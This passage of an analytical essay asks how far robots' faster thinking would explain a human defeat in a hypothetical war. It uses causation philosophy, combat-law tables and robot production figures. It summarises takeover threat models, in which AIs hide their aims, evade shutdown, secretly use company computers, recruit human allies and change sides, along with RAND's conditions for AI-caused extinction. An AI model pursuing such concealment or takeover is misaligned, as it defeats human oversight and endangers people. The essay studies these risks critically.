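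Woodward also wants an explanation to cover a range of possible changes. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only until it breaks. The effect of thinking speed probably has limits too. Slowness explains why GPT-3.5 lost at StarCraft when its answers were badly delayed, but it won every game at its normal speed, so answering faster couldn't have won it more games.

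The explanation also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not last year. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought had none, but a failure to store enough food might.

The explanation for the war's outcome also depends on what we compare. If we ask why the robots won rather than the humans, the answer must be a difference between the two sides, and speed is one candidate. But we could also ask why the humans lost in 2050 when they would have won in 2040. If the robots thought equally fast in both years, the answer must be something else, such as the factories the robots built in between.

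Lipton admits that there is seldom only one relevant difference, and he leaves open what to say when there are several. An army of superintelligent robots would differ from a human army in nearly every way.

### When several advantages are each enough

A result is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. For example, two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If either gunman had not fired, the victim would still have died. So if we change only one thing at a time, neither gunman seems to have caused the death.

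One remedy is to change two things, as geneticists do when they suspect that a gene has a backup. They switch off the backup, then vary the main gene and see whether the animal or plant changes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers have proposed other solutions, such as Andreas and Günther's (2022) analysis, in which each overdetermining event counts as a cause.

We can do the same with the robots by taking away their speed, then their other advantages, then both. Suppose quick decisions make each robot four times as effective as a human soldier, as they would if deciding took three-quarters of the decision cycle. Suppose all its other advantages together make it five times as effective, which is an invented figure, so that a robot with both is 20 times as effective. Under the square law, robots outnumbered three to one need to be more than nine times as effective as humans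 to win.

| Humans per robot | Effectiveness needed | Speed only (4 times) | Other advantages only (5 times) | Both (20 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | Robots win | Robots win | Robots win |
| 2.2 | 4.84 times | Robots lose | Robots win | Robots win |
| 3 | 9 times | Robots lose | Robots lose | Robots win |
| 5 | 25 times | Robots lose | Robots lose | Robots lose |

The robots are equally fast in every row, but their speed doesn't always explain the result. With 1.5 humans per robot, either the robots' speed or their other advantages would be enough for them to win. With 2.2, their other advantages are enough but their speed alone isn't, so slow human thinking doesn't explain the humans' defeat. With three, the robots need both to win, and slow human thinking explains the defeat about as well as the robots' other advantages do. With five, the humans win.

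Speed can affect how the robots win even when it doesn't decide whether they win. If 1,000 of these robots fight 1,500 humans, they win and lose 58 robots. Without their speed, they still win but lose 258. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which a switch sends power to either the left or right bulb of a lamp. Flipping the switch changes which bulb lights the room, but the room is lit either way. Slow thinking might likewise explain why the humans lost in a week instead of a year, even if they would have lost anyway.

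### What the robots would have besides speed

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, lists six advantages that machine minds could eventually have over ours. Besides serial speed, they are size, easy copying, the ability to edit themselves, better algorithms, and the ability to work around the clock without losing motivation.

Copying could matter most in an army, which could run a copy of its best fighter in every robot. Setting up today's robots still takes time, though. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot took about four months to get its first robot workstation running in a factory and one to two weeks for each later copy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

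Copies would also share plans more easily than humans do. A human officer has to explain an order and hope everyone understands it the same way. Robots with the same mind could send each other the plan and the reasoning behind it, and each could predict what the others would do if the radio failed. But they would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all. Some of the teams that beat OpenAI Five did so more than once.

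Robots wouldn't get tired. If soldiers work eight-hour shifts, an army needs three of them to keep one guard post occupied all day. One robot could do the same job as long as somebody changed its batteries, even if it thought no faster than the soldiers.

Robots also wouldn't need to be afraid. Firing to keep the enemy's heads down wouldn't stop a robot that didn't mind being hit. If the robot had sent a copy of its memory elsewhere, the army would keep its experience even if the robot was destroyed. Commanders could therefore send robots on missions that a human would be unlikely to survive, as they already do with exploding drones. AISafety.info argues that if courage and determination matter more than intelligence, as people sometimes say, the processes that make machines more intelligent could also make them more determined.

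The robots might also have the advantage of surprise. If they already worked in human factories and armies, they could choose when to start the war. That would require patience and secrecy more than speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also combine machines' speed with the ability to copy themselves, vast memories and sounder reasoning in *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, from the online material for their book. They compare people who expect such machines to have a fatal flaw to dodos writing a film in which they defeat the humans who invaded their island. It's a good comparison for superior minds and weapons, but not much use for judging the effect of speed, because human neurons aren't much faster than a bird's.

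### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that machines wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat us. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He assumes that creating it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. So:

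10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

A company could use the computing power that created one such mind to run some 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky concludes that a population of machines as large as humanity, with human-like skills and the aim of taking over, would threaten civilisation even if no machine was cleverer than a person.

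The figure of 300 million copies is very uncertain. If running a mind took 100 times as much computing as assumed, there would be only three million. The copies might also all make the same mistakes, whereas 300 million people would disagree with each other and catch some of their mistakes.

But speed and numbers are closely related in this calculation. If the hardware allowed it, the computing power for 300 million minds at human speed could instead run 30,000 minds at 10,000 times human speed. If the 300 million slower minds could win a war, slow human thinking wouldn't explain the defeat, because the winners would think just as slowly.

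These minds would have no bodies at first, and people could switch off their computers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way round this. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or pretend to work for a company while using its computers for themselves. Once they had a safe base, they could build factories and robots there. This is the weakest part of his argument as an account of a war, because it depends on people not noticing or not acting in time. A faster mind might hide better, but if nobody looked for years, one of ordinary speed might also go unnoticed.

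### What humans would start with

There are about eight billion humans, and they start with nearly all the land, weapons, power stations and factories. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Robots need electricity, metals and spare parts, and people currently run the power grid, mine the metals and make the parts.

There are also very few humanoid robots. According to Fortune (2026), manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 of them in 2025. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, which brings the total to about 32,000 in a year and a half. The US armed forces alone have about two million active and reserve members, or more than 60 for each of those robots.

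But production is growing quickly. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) projects 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If shipments grew at a steady rate, manufacturers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids over those five years, or about one for every 7,000 people. AgiBot is more optimistic and expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 by itself in 2026, but it shipped only about 8,400 in the first half of the year.

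Sources disagree about what these robots do. TechNode reports that more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60 percent in entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. The two may be classifying some of the same robots differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre fits both the commercial and entertainment categories. Either way, hardly any of them would be useful soldiers.

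An army of robots needn't look like people, as the drones in Ukraine show. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that a record five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Most of these are arms fixed in one place. They couldn't attack a city, but they could help build machines that could, if somebody kept them supplied.

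Humans may lose some of their advantages before a war begins. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will push companies and countries to hand more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will fall behind their rivals. He expects people to check the machines' work at first, then stop to save money after months or years without a mistake. If machines already controlled the power stations when a war began, the robots would start with one of the advantages that humans have now.

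So the date of the war matters a great deal. In 2026, even very clever robots would need people to keep them running. If machines did most of the work and much of the fighting, people might be the more dependent side.

### Defeat and extinction

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

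They found that even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They couldn't rule out extinction through engineered diseases or deliberately heating the planet, but judged that either would be "immensely challenging to carry out".

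According to the study, an AI would need all of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Speed isn't on the list, though fast thinking might help with persuasion and hiding, and perhaps with gaining control of machines. It would help much less with keeping power stations running after the engineers had died, because that takes working robots and spare parts.

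Extinction is much harder to bring about than defeat, however. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone. In an ordinary war, a country can lose with most of its people still alive, as Japan did in 1945. So even if some people would survive, as RAND found, the robots could still win.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related objection that once humans had lost control for good, an AI that wanted to kill them all could take as long as it liked, even billions of years, and wouldn't need advanced technology. If that's right, speed could matter only while people still had a chance of stopping the robots.

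### Four versions of the war

To find out how much depends on speed, we can imagine the same war with different speeds on each side.

| Who is fast | Likely result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, without limit | Humans win if they survive the opening | Whether the robots' main lead was in planning or in machines |
| Nobody, because the robots think at human speed | Robots can still win | Whether their skill and numbers outweigh what humans start with |
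| Robots, which have no other advantage | Robots win at even odds and lose if heavily outnumbered | How many more people and weapons the humans have |
| Both sides, because humans have fast machines too | The side with more machines and supplies wins | Whether the humans' machines stay loyal and can act without waiting for approval |

**Humans with unlimited speed.** Suppose humans could think for as long as they liked in no time at all, but kept their present bodies and weapons. They would always have enough time to plan, but they would still communicate slowly. An order of 3,000 words takes 20 minutes to read aloud, and robots could send it in well under a second. A very fast officer could work out some of the order in advance, but not the parts that depended on what only the commander had seen. Human soldiers' muscles would also be no faster, so robots might still win at close range.

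Such humans could probably turn the war around if the robots had been winning through better plans. But if the robots had been winning because they had ten times as many tanks, the humans would have to hold out until they could build more. They could design better tanks at once but would still need months or years to produce them.

A human victory in this version wouldn't show that slow thinking explained the original defeat, because unlimited speed gives humans far more than the robots had. In Lipton's example, a runner named Johnson takes steroids and beats another runner, Christie. The steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie only if Christie took none. Christie would have won on a motorcycle, but not having one doesn't explain the loss, because Johnson didn't have one either. To test whether slow thinking explains the humans' defeat, we should raise them only to the robots'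 speed. We would learn more if the humans lost with unlimited speed, because that would show that speed alone couldn't have saved them.

**Robots at human speed.** Slowing the robots to human speed is the cleanest test of the explanation claim, but we have to decide when to do it. Suppose they had spent a year preparing at 1,000 times human speed. If we slowed them on the first morning of the war, they would still have the results of a thousand years of thought. If we slowed them a year earlier, they would have only one year's preparation, as the humans did. The robots might win the first war and lose the second. Slow human thinking would then explain the defeat through its effect on the preparations, not on the fighting.

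It also matters what made the robots superintelligent. If they were only faster than people, slowing them down would leave them with human-like minds. They could still win by numbers, as Karnofsky argues, but they would need far more bodies than anyone has built. If they also thought better than people, they would be more like OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 with reactions hardly faster than theirs. Such robots would probably win at human speed if there were millions of them, armed and with their own power stations, but they would probably lose if there were only 32,000 humanoids that people could stop charging.

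To test whether speed alone is enough, suppose 1,000 robots fight 1,000 humans with the same weapons and skill, and quick decisions make each robot four times as effective. Under the square law, the robots win with 866 left. But almost any advantage is enough to win an otherwise even fight. If the robots thought at human speed but had rifles that were 10 percent more effective, they would still win, with about 300 left. Winning an even fight therefore doesn't show that speed alone is enough to conquer the world, any more than it shows that slightly better rifles are.

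The claim that speed is enough is interesting only when the other side has a head start. With a fourfold advantage, the robots can at best draw against twice their number, and humans start with a much larger majority than that. If we take "nothing else" literally, the robots wouldn't have weapons or bodies. They would be fast minds on somebody's computer and would have to persuade people to give them everything else.

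The robots couldn't go through a long war with faster thinking but no better weapons, because thinking faster would eventually let them develop better weapons. If they then won, their speed may have been enough of an advantage to win the war.

**Fast machines on both sides.** Here we assume humans have AI that is as fast as the robots and stays on their side. If a person has to approve every action, the human side is still slow. If not, the two armies of machines are equally fast, and the result depends on things like factories, fuel and numbers. Humans would start with most of these, so they would have a good chance of winning, though they would do very little of the fighting or planning themselves.

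Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power would protect anyone. If the machines on both sides had goals of their own and could cooperate, he thinks the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, not on which company or country each AI belonged to. His objection is about loyalty, so it would apply equally to machines that thought at human speed. But slow human thinking could still help explain a human defeat if it kept people from noticing in time that the machines were about to change sides.

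Countries could also try to offset a rival's speed by building equally fast machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) examines what might happen if the United States and China compete to build superintelligence first. One fear is that the winner could disarm the loser, for example by finding all its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a country could survive with slower machines than its rival. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would encourage both countries to neglect safety and could end with neither in control of its machines.

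### The army in the question

The phrase "an army of superintelligent robots" implies advantages besides speed. "Robots" implies bodies, and "army" implies numbers, weapons, fuel and some way of replacing losses. "Superintelligent" may imply better judgement as well as speed. The question doesn't specify how the robots got these advantages or whether humans still control the power supply.

Even if robots with a million armed bodies and better plans might win at any speed, slow human thinking could still help explain the defeat, because the robots may have got their army by thinking quickly. They might have designed the bodies, earned the money for the factories and hidden their intentions before any human understood what was happening. In that case, slowing them ten years before the battle might have prevented them from building the army, though slowing them on the day would change nothing.

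Taking the robot army for granted can also make speed look more important than it is. The same robots might have won at a human pace, but most people who picture the war blame the defeat on how quickly the robots think, because that is the strange part. If people had built the army themselves and handed over control of it, as Hendrycks fears, the robots could have thought slowly from the start and still won. The humans would have lost largely because they had given away their weapons, factories and power stations, a mistake they could have made over decades with plenty of time to think.
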